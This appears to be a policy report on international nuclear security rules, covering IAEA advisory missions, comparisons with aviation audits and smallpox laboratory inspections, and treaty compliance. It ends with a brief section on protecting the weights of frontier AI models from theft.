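Secrecy is the best-supported reason for keeping nuclear security national. Governments have cited confidentiality in official texts since the 2001 experts' report, and an attacker who knows a site's weak points clearly has an advantage. The argument is strongest against requiring states to report their security arrangements in detail, and weakest against publishing a minimum standard.

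The next most important reason is the state's control of armed force and vetting. The 2005 conference record shows that it affected the wording of the Amendment, and national practices differed in ways that a detailed treaty could not easily override. Governments could still accept general duties in this area, as the Convention's rules on shipments show.

Governments' wish to exempt military material is the best-documented motive, since it appears in the treaty text and the negotiating history. It ranks third because it does not explain why civilian sites lack binding standards.

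The fourth argument is that countries face different threats. The 1997 survey confirms that practice varied, but this was partly because some countries lacked precautions. The argument also doesn't account for the danger to other countries.

The fifth reason is the fear that international security rules would hinder peaceful uses of nuclear energy and disarmament. Developing countries have expressed this fear consistently for decades, and they have a real grievance because military material is exempt. But the record contains no case in which security rules blocked a legitimate civilian project.

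Cost may have mattered more than the evidence shows, because few governments would admit in public that they wanted to save money on guarding plutonium. The evidence is mostly guesses by outsiders, and the officials known to have complained about money were asking for a binding rule to help them get funding.

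## Why does the IAEA not inspect nuclear security, when other bodies do inspect security?

IAEA inspectors regularly visit nuclear plants to check the accounts of nuclear material, but their mandate does not include checking the fences, guards or alarms that protect it. A plant can therefore pass inspection with its back gate unlocked, as long as all the plutonium is in place.

Governments accept outside security checks in other fields. Foreign auditors examine airports under an aviation treaty, and the World Health Organization (WHO) sends teams to the two laboratories that keep smallpox virus. Airports and virus laboratories also have security details to keep secret, so secrecy alone cannot explain why nuclear plants have no comparable inspection.

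### What safeguards can catch

Safeguards need outside inspectors because a government that diverted plutonium to a bomb program would also falsify its books.

One argument against international inspections is that a government is a victim when thieves take plutonium. It wants to catch them and can send its own regulator to test the guards and alarms, so foreign inspectors would only repeat work that the state already has good reason to do. This argument addresses the suspicion that a government is lying, but it is weaker against neglect, because a government can sincerely want good security and still fail to fund it or notice that it has broken down.

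Safeguards are also too slow to stop a theft. The agency aims to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium within about a month. That may be soon enough for other governments to confront a state that is building a weapon, but thieves need only one night to take the material. Bunn and Steinhausler expected safeguards to reveal a theft eventually, but doubted that this would deter thieves who planned to be gone by then.

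The inspections do help security a little. A broken seal can show that someone has opened a reactor, and a radiation monitor can show tampering. Bunn considered such controls a benefit to physical security, although the treaty does not require them for that purpose.

Extending safeguards inspections to cover physical security, such as fences and guards, would still leave a large gap. The NPT does not require safeguards in the five states it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, and it cannot require them in states that never joined. Much of the world's weapons-usable material is in those countries.

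### An advisory mission, step by step

The IAEA's closest equivalent to a security inspection is an advisory mission under the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which the agency created in 1995 after a series of nuclear smuggling cases. The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) set out the procedure for these missions.

A mission begins with a formal letter from the government. Three or four months before the visit, an IAEA official and the team leader travel to the country to settle the scope, the sites and the people the team will interview. The government chooses from five modules: the national system of laws and regulation, nuclear facilities, transport, radioactive sources, and computer security. A government worried about its plutonium store could therefore leave it out and request a review of only its laws and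 the radioactive sources in its hospitals.

The agency picks the experts from its member states, and the host approves each one after seeing a short career summary. According to *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016), there are usually five to nine experts. They include specialists in nuclear law, response forces and computer security, and they should come from countries with different approaches. The host sends its laws and regulations in English at least a month ahead.

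The visit normally lasts ten working days. The experts read documents, interview officials and plant staff, and watch how guards and equipment work, sometimes during an exercise. They meet daily to compare findings. Under the guidelines, they "can and should be judgmental", but an interview must not become an interrogation.

The host country decides how much the team sees. According to the guidelines, a team may not have the time or access to judge whether a site's defenses would work, which requires knowing the design basis threat and how long the barriers would delay an attacker. The experts then look at how the country tests its own defenses. They can learn, for instance, that a regulator never runs exercises, but not whether the response force would arrive in time.

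The team sorts its findings into three kinds. A recommendation calls for an improvement and must be based on a treaty, the code of conduct on radioactive sources, the Nuclear Security Fundamentals or the second-tier Recommendations. A suggestion can be based on the lower-tier guides or on good practice elsewhere. A good practice is something that other countries might copy. To make a recommendation, the team has to point to a text that the country falls short of. In that narrow sense, it already measures countries against non-binding guidance, even though the guidelines say that a mission is "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards".

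The host discusses a working draft with the team, receives a full draft at the closing meeting and has four weeks to comment. Only two copies of the final report exist, one for the host and one for the agency. The agency treats its copy as highly confidential and gives no part of the report to anyone else without the host's express permission. Before leaving the country, the team returns or destroys the sensitive information it has collected.

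The host then decides what to do about the findings. It can ask the agency for training, help with legislation or a follow-up mission, ideally three to five years later, in which some of the same experts check what has changed. It can also keep the report confidential and do nothing, and other governments would not know.

If a team finds that a research reactor's alarms ring in an office that is empty at night, a conscientious government will fix the problem within weeks. But a negligent government faces no penalty for ignoring it, and its neighbors will read only that the mission took place. Bernard Stauffer of the Swiss nuclear regulator said at an IAEA event in 2023 that a host should see a mission as a chance to challenge its own system, "but not as a grading".

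The agency does share some of what the teams learn. With the host's permission, it adds good practices to a database that officials designated by each country can consult. The database held 532 good practices in 2023. It doesn't include failures, so a regulator can learn from it how another country trains its guards, but not which mistakes teams keep finding.

### Who has hosted a mission

By the autumn of 2023 the agency had completed 100 missions in 60 countries and at its own laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria. Twenty-two were follow-ups. Europe hosted 60 missions, Asia and the Pacific 18, Africa 11, Latin America and the Caribbean nine, and North America two. More than 250 experts had taken part.

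The total has since grown to at least 107 missions. The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) shows teams at work in Japan, Romania, Rwanda, the United States and Zimbabwe in 2024. The count also includes missions to the Netherlands in late 2023 and China in 2026. In July 2026 Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, still gave the total only as more than 100 missions in more than 60 countries.

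At least four nuclear-armed states have hosted IAEA security missions. France had received one by 2016, according to Nilsson and colleagues. Daily Energy Insider reported that a team visited Britain's Sellafield nuclear site and the port of Barrow in 2011, and that a follow-up team came in February 2016. China received its first mission, which visited the Fangjiashan power plant, in 2017. Its 12-day follow-up mission in 2026 was the first anywhere to examine the protection of a small modular reactor.

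The United States has hosted two of these reviews. Bunn had asked in 2000 whether they could extend beyond the smaller and poorer countries that then received them, and whether America might set an example. In 2013 nine experts from eight countries reviewed the rules for civilian sites licensed by the American nuclear regulator, according to the IAEA (2013). The IAEA (2024) later sent another nine-person team to a critical-experiments facility, used for reactor experiments, at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

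It is unclear whether Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea has ever hosted a security mission. The IAEA team that Russia received in the autumn of 2026 reviewed the regulation of nuclear and radiation safety, as RIA Novosti (2026) reported. The agency's head of safety and security praised the results. The Russian word *bezopasnost* means both safety and security, so a reader could easily mistake the headline for a verdict on physical security.

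These numbers are impressive for a voluntary service, and they weaken the claim that foreigners can never look at a country's nuclear defenses, but they are poor evidence of how good those defenses are. In May 2024 the agency's Director General handed the final report on the US mission to a deputy secretary of energy at a ceremony in Vienna, according to the US Department of Energy (2024). The handover was public, but the report itself went to the host. Xinhua's account of the Chinese follow-up reports the team's praise but no recommendations.

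Hosts can publish more. Nilsson and colleagues found that the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada had released the results on their national regulatory systems. They argued that such findings are seldom sensitive, unlike the details of a particular site. A government that refuses to publish findings about its regulator's independence is probably protecting its reputation, since they would be of little use to a thief.

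### Bunn's proposal for the Security Council

In 2000 Bunn suggested that the IAEA's Board might ask safeguards inspectors to collect data on physical protection during their visits. He went further in Arms Control Today a few years later, after Resolution 1540 had made "appropriate effective" protection a legal duty. A Security Council committee was reading states' compliance reports and had hired experts. Bunn thought these experts could hardly travel from country to country checking physical protection, and he saw no sense in a second corps of international inspectors for plants that IAEA inspectors already visited.

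He proposed training the IAEA's inspectors to assess physical protection while they were at a plant to check its nuclear material accounts. They would tell the plant's operator about any problem and send a copy of their report to the Council's committee. The Council could also set more definite standards and ask the IAEA to carry out a series of inspections against them.

The Council has not given the inspectors the task of checking security, although the scheme has an obvious appeal. The inspectors already have visas, travel budgets and a right to enter, and they would need no special training to notice a lapse such as an unlocked gate. Their checks would also have given people outside a country a way to find out whether its government was meeting a binding duty, which they lacked.

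Governments would probably object first on grounds of secrecy. The report of an advisory mission stays with the host and the agency. Under Bunn's scheme, it would go to a committee of fifteen governments, ten of which change over time, and some members may be the host's rivals. Bunn's partial answer was "managed access", a practice from arms control agreements in which the host limits what inspectors see so that they can check one thing without learning another. This would protect the site during the visit, but it would not help with a written report that lists the site's weaknesses.

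A second difficulty is the inspectors' competence. A team of security specialists on an advisory mission may spend two weeks in a country and still be unable to say whether a site's defenses would hold. An inspector trained to account for nuclear material would learn far less in an afternoon. That inspector could usefully report missing barriers and absent guards, but a plant with both in place could still fall to a well-prepared attack.

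The inspectors would also need specific requirements to inspect against. Resolution 1540 does not define the "appropriate effective" measures it requires, so a government told that its fence was inadequate could fairly ask which rule it had broken. Some analysts also questioned whether the Security Council had the authority to demand even written reports.

Perhaps the most serious risk is to safeguards. If hosts came to think inspectors were mapping their defenses, they might delay visits or restrict routes through the plant, and the agency could become less able to detect a bomb program. Iran already says that leaks of confidential information have helped saboteurs. Bunn's proposal would have been most acceptable in countries with little to hide, and it would have missed many of the most important stores because they were not under safeguards.

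### A presence in wartime

The IAEA does have staff who monitor a plant under military threat. Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022, and a small IAEA team has been stationed there in rotation since that September. The team reports publicly on shelling, lost power lines and the state of the equipment. The danger continues. Vindobona's *IAEA Expresses Concern* (2026) reports a drone attack on the plant in August 2026.

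The IAEA team is at the plant because Ukraine wanted it there and Russia, which controls access, lets it in. It sees only what the occupiers allow and cannot give anyone orders. Governments have tolerated a permanent foreign presence at a nuclear plant in an emergency, but they have not created a right to inspect security at plants in peacetime.

### How outsiders audit airports

Nilsson and colleagues recommended that governments study aviation as a model for nuclear security reviews. Airports and nuclear plants both have restricted areas, employees who need background checks, detection equipment whose limits an attacker would like to know, and police who answer to the national government.

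The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency with 193 member states. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, lets a council of elected member states adopt international standards by a two-thirds vote. A new standard takes effect unless a majority of members objects. Unlike the Amendment on nuclear material, a standard needs no ratification, so it can bind all members within months.

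The council adopted the security standards, Annex 17 to the treaty, in 1974, after a wave of hijackings. Like the IAEA's texts, the annex uses both "shall" and "should", but it reserves "shall" for standards and "should" for recommended practices, which states are free not to follow. The standards require each state to have a written national security program, name a responsible authority, screen passengers and their cabin bags, check the background of people who work unescorted in restricted areas, and test its own airports.

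Article 38 of the treaty lets a state depart from a standard that it finds impracticable to comply with, provided that it notifies ICAO of the difference at once. ICAO then informs the other members. For example, a country that cannot afford to screen airport staff in the way the annex requires can keep its existing practice without breaking the treaty, as long as it gives this notice. Every government whose airlines land there can then decide whether to accept the risk. A country that departs from INFCIRC/225 does not have to notify anyone.

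Until 2002, ICAO had no general program for checking whether states reported their aviation security accurately. After the attacks of September 2001, ministers backed regular audits of every member, and the first took place in November 2002. By the end of 2007, auditors had visited about 180 states. An audit team examines the national authority, then visits an airport to see whether the written rules are followed in practice. The state must then submit a plan to correct the problems the auditors found. Since 2015, ICAO has varied the type and timing of audits according to risk.

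ICAO calls the audits mandatory, but its auditors can't enter a country without the state's consent. Each state signs an agreement with ICAO that sets the terms of the visit. All the members decided on the audits together, which makes them close to compulsory because a refusal stands out, while a government that never invites a nuclear advisory mission attracts no such attention.

ICAO handled the need for secrecy by restricting who could see its audit results. At first, only the audited state and a few ICAO staff could see them. In 2007 the members asked for limited openness, and governments can now use a restricted website to view a chart of how fully each country carries out the main elements of security oversight. The chart does not show specific weaknesses at individual airports. Since 2010, ICAO has also alerted all other members when a state allows flights to continue despite a failing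 that puts them at immediate risk, and does not correct it. Neither the charts nor the alerts are public.

In its 2017 global security plan, ICAO aimed for 80 percent of states to score above 65 percent on implementation by 2020. A target that low, fifteen years after the first audits, suggests that many states were still far from meeting standards that had bound them for decades. The scores also measure a government's oversight and are a poor guide to whether a particular screener would spot a bomb. Audits have given governments a shared picture of where aviation security is weak, which they lack for nuclear plants, but have not brought weak states up to standard.

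### The two smallpox laboratories

WHO's inspections are more open, though they cover only two sites. After the eradication of smallpox, which WHO's members declared in 1980, countries destroyed or handed over their remaining samples of the virus. Since the 1980s the only authorized stocks have been in the United States and Russia. They are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at Vector, an institute near Novosibirsk that was once part of the Soviet biological weapons program.

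International teams inspect both laboratories about every two years, checking containment, the risk of accidents and the security of the stocks. In 2007 WHO's member states asked that the inspection reports be made public once sensitive scientific and security details had been removed. Anyone can therefore read an outside assessment of a laboratory that holds one of the most dangerous viruses known, even though the two host countries are the largest nuclear powers and have strong reasons for secrecy.

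The inspections depend on the hosts' consent, because resolutions of WHO's members do not bind the hosts as a treaty would. The inspections also cover only what a country has declared. Two decades of careful inspections in Atlanta, for example, could not have found the forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s that a scientist discovered in July 2014 while clearing out a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland. At least some of that virus was still alive.

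| | Airport audits | Smallpox inspections | Nuclear advisory missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is expected to accept them | All ICAO members | The United States and Russia | Only states that ask |
| Main yardstick | Binding standards, with notice of differences | WHO's requirements for the two laboratories | Treaties and non-binding guidance |
| Timing | Set by ICAO | About every two years | Chosen by the host |
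| What other governments see | Charts, and alerts about urgent failings | Edited reports | Whatever the host releases |
| What the public sees | Overall figures | Edited reports | Whatever the host releases |

### Does nuclear security share the same conditions?

Secrecy is a reason to edit a report or limit its readers, but not a convincing reason to keep every outsider away, and the governments that have hosted advisory missions evidently agree. Governments accepted airport audits and smallpox inspections because other pressures were strong enough to make them work around the secrecy.

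In aviation, the strongest pressure for security inspections is that everyone is visibly exposed to everyone else's mistakes. In 1988 a bomb in a suitcase that had come through Frankfurt destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Passengers of many nationalities depend every day on guards at airports their own governments do not run. Stolen plutonium could kill many more people just as far from the guards who failed to protect it, but that has not yet happened.

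Aviation also has a penalty that works quickly. Since 1985, American law has required the government to assess foreign airports with flights to the United States, and if an airport does not improve, it can warn travelers and stop the flights. A country that depends on tourists cannot ignore that for long. Nuclear suppliers can apply similar pressure when a country wants a new reactor or fuel. That pressure is much weaker once the plant is running, and a state that already has its plutonium and makes its own fuel may not need foreign suppliers.

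Inspection works for smallpox mainly because only two laboratories hold the virus. One team can visit both in a few weeks, and each host country learns that the other's stock is under control. Openness probably also helps the two countries justify keeping the virus, since WHO's members set several dates for destroying the last stocks and then postponed them.

Nuclear plants are far more numerous. Nilsson and colleagues counted 447 power reactors and 241 research reactors in 2016. They estimated that a regular system of reviews would need about 20 missions a year, half to countries with nuclear programs and half to those with strong radioactive sources. The agency had averaged 3.6 a year over the previous two decades. There were too few qualified experts, no certification for them, and no common procedure for giving them security clearance. Even if every government asked for a mission, the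 agency would need years before it could send them all.

The problem is smaller if inspectors concentrate on the material thieves would most want. According to Bunn, only 12 countries held separated civilian plutonium around 2000: Belgium, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Several have already let foreign experts look at parts of their security. The agency could visit each country every two or three years and share its findings on laws and regulators with the other eleven without revealing where the sensors are.

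Such an arrangement would need support from Russia and India, as well as from governments that have shown they prefer to choose the timing and scope themselves. The experts who ruled out peer review in May 2001 had no working example of global security audits. When governments met to adopt the Amendment in July 2005, ICAO's auditors had been visiting airports for more than two years, but the treaty still left out peer review.

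## How has non-binding guidance gained force, and has it worked?

INFCIRC/225 is not binding by itself. Its recommendations gain force when a regulator copies them into law, when a supplier makes them a condition of trade, or when governments promise one another to follow them. A company that ignores them can then lose its license, and a country can lose its fuel supplier. Resolution 1540 adds a duty that applies to every state but doesn't specify the measures.

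### National licenses

Most of the guidance's practical force comes from national regulators, which turn its measures into license conditions. This can take years. The IAEA issued Revision 5 in 2011, and by 2012 Japan had amended its regulations to include many of the new recommendations. But Japanese employers had traditionally judged their own staff, and Japan did not add the recommended trustworthiness checks for people who work in sensitive areas to its nuclear rules until 2016.

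The weakness of this route is that one government writes, enforces and can relax the rule. A neighboring country that thinks the rule too lenient has no standing before the regulator.

### Conditions of trade

A supplier can ask for more than the buyer's own law requires. George Bunn noted in Arms Control Today that the IAEA's recommendations are voluntary unless the state supplying the nuclear material insists on them. Some suppliers had asked buyers to provide fences, walls and other protection, but he found practices still varied considerably.

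Exporting countries coordinate these demands through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they formed after India's nuclear test of 1974. India had made the plutonium for that test in a reactor Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. Under the group's guidelines, first published in 1978, the exporter and the buyer should agree on levels of physical protection for the items supplied. The guidelines don't bind the group's members, but the agreement an exporter then signs with a buyer usually binds both countries. Voluntary guidelines can therefore lead to a legal duty to follow the IAEA's guidance, which is also voluntary.

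Common conditions also make it harder for a buyer to play one supplier against another. Russia and China both belong to the group, so a country that dislikes an American condition on guards should, in principle, face a similar one from either of them.

American law goes further than the guidelines. The Atomic Energy Act requires agreements on significant nuclear cooperation to include a guarantee from the partner of adequate physical security. American officials also visit foreign sites that hold material from the United States, and their findings are some of the best evidence on whether supply conditions work. American teams made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010 and found that the sites met the IAEA's guidelines only about half the time, according to a 2011 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

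The figure is an imperfect measure, because the teams did not choose sites at random and a site could fail on a small point. Still, many of these countries fell short of the adequate protection they had promised their supplier. The auditors also found that the cooperation agreements gave American agencies no specific right of access to check physical security, so the United States depended on its partners' goodwill to find out whether they were keeping a binding promise.

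### A duty without a definition

Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" physical protection without defining the phrase. In *Protecting Nuclear Materials and Facilities Against the Full Spectrum of Plausible Threats*, Matthew Bunn, Roth and Tobey argue that a system is appropriate and effective only if it can defeat the kinds of theft that might plausibly occur in the country concerned. They also read the duty as covering nuclear weapons and related materials, which would include the military stocks that the Convention leaves out.

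The Security Council has not adopted that interpretation, so a government could argue that a fence and a few guards are appropriate because it faces little danger. Although INFCIRC/225 is not law, it can help settle such an argument. A government that follows it closely has a good case that its measures are appropriate, while one that ignores it has to explain what it does instead.

The Council set up a committee to collect reports from states on how they were carrying out the resolution. By December 2006, 133 states had reported and 58 had not, according to Arms Control Today. The committee had not asked the Council to issue a mandatory order to any of the 58. More than 180 states have since submitted at least one report, and the Council has extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

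The committee can learn from a written report which laws a country has passed, but little about whether its guards are alert. The Council could in theory impose sanctions for weak protection, but any permanent member could veto them, and all five have nuclear arsenals whose details they want to keep private.

### The summits and the 2014 pledge

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. A year later he invited the leaders of 46 other countries to Washington for the first Nuclear Security Summit. Summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

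The summits' joint statements were cautious because they had to be acceptable to every participant. The more interesting results were the national pledges that leaders brought, such as giving up a stock of highly enriched uranium, and the joint pledges made by groups of willing countries. A reluctant government could stay out of a joint pledge but couldn't block it.

The summits also put pressure on countries to ratify the Amendment. In Seoul, leaders said they wanted it in force by 2014. That goal was out of reach by the summit at The Hague, where 14 countries reported progress on the necessary legislation, according to NTI. Twelve countries ratified between February and April 2016, around the time of the last summit. In *Status of the 2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection*, the White House welcomed the ratifications that would bring the Amendment into force.

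The United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, which hosted the first three Nuclear Security Summits, led the most ambitious joint pledge on the guidance itself. At the 2014 summit in The Hague, 35 countries, including the three hosts, France, Israel and the United Kingdom, joined a statement on strengthening nuclear security implementation, which the IAEA circulated later that year as INFCIRC/869. China, India, Russia and Pakistan were not among the original signatories, though China and India joined in 2016.

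Each government promised to meet the intent of the Nuclear Security Fundamentals and the three Recommendations, through its own laws or in other ways. It also promised to assess its own security arrangements, host periodic reviews by foreign experts, act on their recommendations, and make sure that the people in charge of security were demonstrably competent.

The pledge brought back peer review and a commitment to INFCIRC/225, two subjects that the experts had excluded from the Amendment in 2001. The five European governments that had resisted discussing a revision of the Convention in 1999 all signed the pledge. Their views may have changed, or they may have found it easier to make a promise that no court could enforce and whose details they could interpret themselves. A country can "meet the intent" of INFCIRC/225 with measures other than those it recommends, and a signatory that never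 invites a review risks only embarrassment.

### Two kilograms of plutonium

Suppose a country stores two kilograms of separated civilian plutonium and then ships it to a second country, where a plant will make it into reactor fuel. A bilateral agreement requires the buyer to follow INFCIRC/225. Both countries have joined the Convention and the Amendment, and Resolution 1540 applies throughout.

| | Seller's store | Journey between countries | Buyer's fuel plant |
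|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | Storage license | Transport rules of each country on the route | Plant license |
| Main treaty rules | Article 2A of the Amendment | Annex I of the Convention | Article 2A and the bilateral agreement |
| Force of INFCIRC/225 | Only what the regulator has adopted | Only what regulators or contracts have adopted | Binding between buyer and seller |
| Who could complain | The regulator; other parties to the Amendment | Regulators; other parties to the Convention, including transit countries | The regulator; the seller; other parties to the Amendment |

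If the night guards at the plutonium store stopped coming to work, the regulator could order the operator to replace them or close the store. If the regulator did nothing, another party to the Amendment could ask for consultations, arguing that a regime that leaves plutonium unguarded is not "appropriate". That party would struggle to prove the facts, because Article 6 of the Convention (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) does not require any party to hand over information that would jeopardize its security or the physical protection of nuclear material.

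The complaint might then go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of the countries had opted out of those procedures. According to NTI, states that have opted out under the Convention include China, France, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and South Korea. The complaining government could also raise the matter with the Security Council's committee.

The rules become more specific when the plutonium leaves the store for the port. The Convention counts the whole trip, from the shipper's gate to the receiver's, as international transport. The seller may not release the material until it has assurances that the shipment will be protected as Annex I requires. For two kilograms of plutonium, that protection includes constant surveillance by escorts and close communication with a response force.

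If the ship docks in a third country with no escort on board, that country has a much stronger case than the government complaining about the store, because it can name the missing measure and has the evidence in its own harbor.

Once the plutonium reaches the fuel plant, Annex I no longer applies, but the bilateral agreement does. Revision 5 recommends that nobody be alone with Category I material, so that one disloyal employee cannot steal some unseen. If the buyer's plant lets technicians work alone, the seller can say that the buyer has broken a specific promise and hold back the next shipment until the plant changes its practice. If the agreement allows, the seller can also demand the plutonium back.

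A country neighboring the buyer could not use the bilateral agreement because it never signed one. That country might be the most likely target of a bomb made from the stolen plutonium, but it would instead have to argue that the plant's practice made the whole regime inappropriate.

### Who has joined the Amendment, and on what terms

The Amendment had 138 parties in spring 2026, including Euratom, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the Dutch government's treaty database. All five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT have joined, as have India, Israel and Pakistan. The main countries that have not joined are North Korea, Iran and Egypt. Iran is a particular concern because it had enriched more than 400 kilograms of uranium to 60 percent by the time of the attacks in June 2025.

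Other countries have accepted only the older rules on shipments. Iraq joined the Convention in 2014 and Zambia in 2016, but neither is listed as a party to the Amendment. Resolution 1540 still applies to both at home.

Some parties have narrowed their commitments. When Belgium ratified in 2013, it declared that the Fundamental Principles were guidelines for carrying out the treaty's other duties and did not "in themselves, constitute legal obligations". This reading is surprising because the paragraph requires parties to apply the principles, and Belgium itself had disliked the paragraph's weaker wording in 2005. Under this reading, another party could complain that Belgium lacked an appropriate regime, but not simply that it had neglected security culture or quality assurance.

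Many parties had also neglected the treaty's easiest duty, which is to inform the IAEA of their laws. By the end of January 2020, only 43 of the Amendment's 123 parties at the time had done so, according to the IAEA's *Report of the Meetings of the Preparatory Committee* (2022). Secrecy does little to excuse this, since most countries publish their laws. Some governments may have had suitable laws but too few staff to submit them, so the figure is better evidence of weak reporting than of weak protection.

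### The 2022 review and the next one

The same preparatory meetings limited what the first review conference could do. Delegates agreed that the review should not assess individual parties, and most accepted that each government would decide for itself whether the treaty was adequate. Some offered a voluntary template for reporting on national laws. Others warned against reporting as extensive as the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires, under which countries review one another's reports at regular meetings.

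The conference opened in Vienna on 28 March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine and weeks after its forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant. The Amendment then had 129 parties, according to the IAEA's *Parties to the Amendment to the Convention on Physical Protection*. Bonnie Jenkins, who in 1998 had written about ways to make physical protection binding, represented the United States. According to NTI, she condemned Russia's actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites as "brazen and irresponsible".

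Even so, the parties adopted a final document by consensus and concluded that the treaty was adequate in the prevailing situation. Case Lackner (2024) writes that observers broadly considered the conference a success, largely because of this agreement. The agreement was a diplomatic achievement in the circumstances, but it is weak evidence about security because nobody at the conference had examined whether any particular country protected its plutonium well.

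Before the conference ended, a majority of the parties asked for a second one to be held at least five years later. It will take place in Vienna in April 2027, a date the *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (March 2026) confirms.

### Signs of improvement

The clearest improvement is that fewer countries have nuclear material that could be stolen to make a bomb. More than 50 countries had weapons-usable material in the early 1990s. In its index, the Nuclear Threat Initiative counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram in 2012, 25 in 2014 and 22 in 2018. Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam dropped off the list between 2012 and 2014 after sending away all or most of their stocks.

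The summits deserve some of the credit, because leaders wanted something to announce and the next meeting gave them a deadline. American money and technical help also mattered, as did Russia's willingness to take back uranium it had once supplied. INFCIRC/225 probably had an indirect effect at most. It raises the cost of keeping highly enriched uranium, which gives a university with an old reactor more reason to give up the fuel. But its recommendations concern how to guard material, so they no longer apply once a country has shipped its uranium abroad.

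There is also good evidence that rules have improved, both in the Amendment and in the regulations that Japan and other countries have rewritten to take account of Revision 5. These changes make better protection more likely, but they do not prove that a given site would stop a determined attack.

### Attacks that some countries leave out

The most serious known gap is that no international text sets a minimum design basis threat. Matthew Bunn and his coauthors report that nuclear security experts in several countries with weapons-usable material dismissed as implausible some kinds of attack that criminals had already used against other well-guarded targets.

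One example is the 2009 robbery of a cash depot at Västberga in Sweden. A gang with automatic weapons landed on the roof in a helicopter and blew open the vault. They had scattered metal spikes on the surrounding roads to delay the police and left a fake bomb at the police heliport. Sweden is not a high-threat country, but much of the gang had come from Serbia. A government that looks only at its own crime figures could easily omit such an attack from its design basis threat.

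In November 2007, two groups of armed men attacked Pelindaba, a South African nuclear site where the government stored hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. One group got through an electrified fence, reached the emergency control center and shot an employee. They escaped after about 45 minutes inside. They did not reach the uranium, and their purpose remains unclear. South Africa did not join the Amendment until February 2024, more than sixteen years later.

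Matthew Bunn and his colleagues propose that every site with weapons-usable material be protected against at least a modest group of well-armed and well-trained attackers who can split into teams, a well-placed insider, and the two working together. This minimum would also include cyberattacks that help the intruders. A country with more dangerous enemies should prepare for threats beyond the minimum, since security that works in Canada might be far too weak in Pakistan.

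One objection is that attackers would learn from a published minimum what they have to beat. The paper responds that countries could state the minimum in general terms and keep any additional protection secret, and that attackers with inside help would already know much more about the site. The first argument is persuasive only if enough countries exceed the minimum. The second is stronger, because insiders took part in nearly all the known thefts of weapons-usable material.

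The authors did not expect a treaty on these lines, because governments had taken decades to negotiate the Amendment and bring it into force. They thought a political pledge by a group of willing countries was more realistic. The pledge would go further than INFCIRC/869 by specifying the kind of attacker that security must be able to defeat and by covering military material.

### Why it is hard to know what worked

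To measure the effect of the guidance, a researcher would need to know how well each site performs and how well it would have performed without the guidance. Countries keep the results of their exercises secret, so researchers can't see how well the sites perform.

The number of thefts is a poor measure of whether the guidance has worked. Environment Africa Magazine (2026) reports IAEA figures of 4,626 incidents with nuclear and other radioactive material from 1993 to 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55 percent of the thefts happened during transport, and in more than 59 percent of those cases the material has not been recovered. But these figures include radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, which are much easier to steal than plutonium. Governments also report incidents voluntarily, and a country that gets better at detecting them may report more and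 appear less safe.

Thefts of weapons-usable material are so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence of good security. A badly guarded store may go untouched for decades because no capable thief tries to rob it.

The second difficulty is the lack of a suitable comparison group of countries without the guidance. INFCIRC/225 has been available to every country since 1975, and Resolution 1540 applied to every state at once. The attacks of September 2001 led many governments to spend more on guards in the same years they were negotiating the Amendment. Comparing the signatories of INFCIRC/869 with other countries would not solve the problem, because governments that already took security seriously were probably the most willing to sign.

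Stricter rules do not guarantee better security. The United States had written more demanding requirements than most countries and had spent heavily on the Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee. Yet in July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the wall of a building full of highly enriched uranium. Alarms went off, but guards were slow to respond.

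Realistic exercises, in which a mock attack force tests the guards, would provide better evidence than treaty membership or incident counts. If a country ran comparable exercises before and after adopting Revision 5, it could at least see whether its own sites had improved, though other governments would have to trust its account of the results.

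## What rules now govern the security of frontier AI weights?

Protecting the weights of frontier AI models, the most capable models of the day, is a problem similar to protecting stored nuclear material. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the files that hold them can run it. As of December 2026, European Union law requires developers to protect the weights of the most capable models, and California law requires large developers to publish how they protect theirs. Neither law specifies what kind of attacker a company must be able to defeat, and no treaty covers the security of weights.

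### Why anyone would steal a file of numbers

A frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering to train, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026). A thief can run the stolen model without paying for the training, using far fewer specialized chips than the developer needed to train it. The agenda warns that a rival country could eliminate a technological lead of years through such a theft.

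Theft also removes the developer's control over how people use the model. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse help with making a pathogen, filters out suspicious answers, and closes the accounts of users who keep asking. A thief, who has no reputation or customers to lose, can run the model without the filter or the account closures and can remove the refusals with some further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the danger to that of an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, except that the stolen model may have none of the mitigations.

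### Why a vault is a poor model for a file

Thieves who copy a model's weights leave the original file in place and unchanged, so the kind of inventory accounting that IAEA inspectors use to detect missing plutonium would not reveal the theft. Any evidence would be in records of who opened the file and what left the network, and a skilled intruder may be able to alter those records.

Stolen model weights are also harder to recover than stolen plutonium, which police can weigh and return. If police seize a hard drive containing stolen weights, they cannot know whether the thief made another copy.

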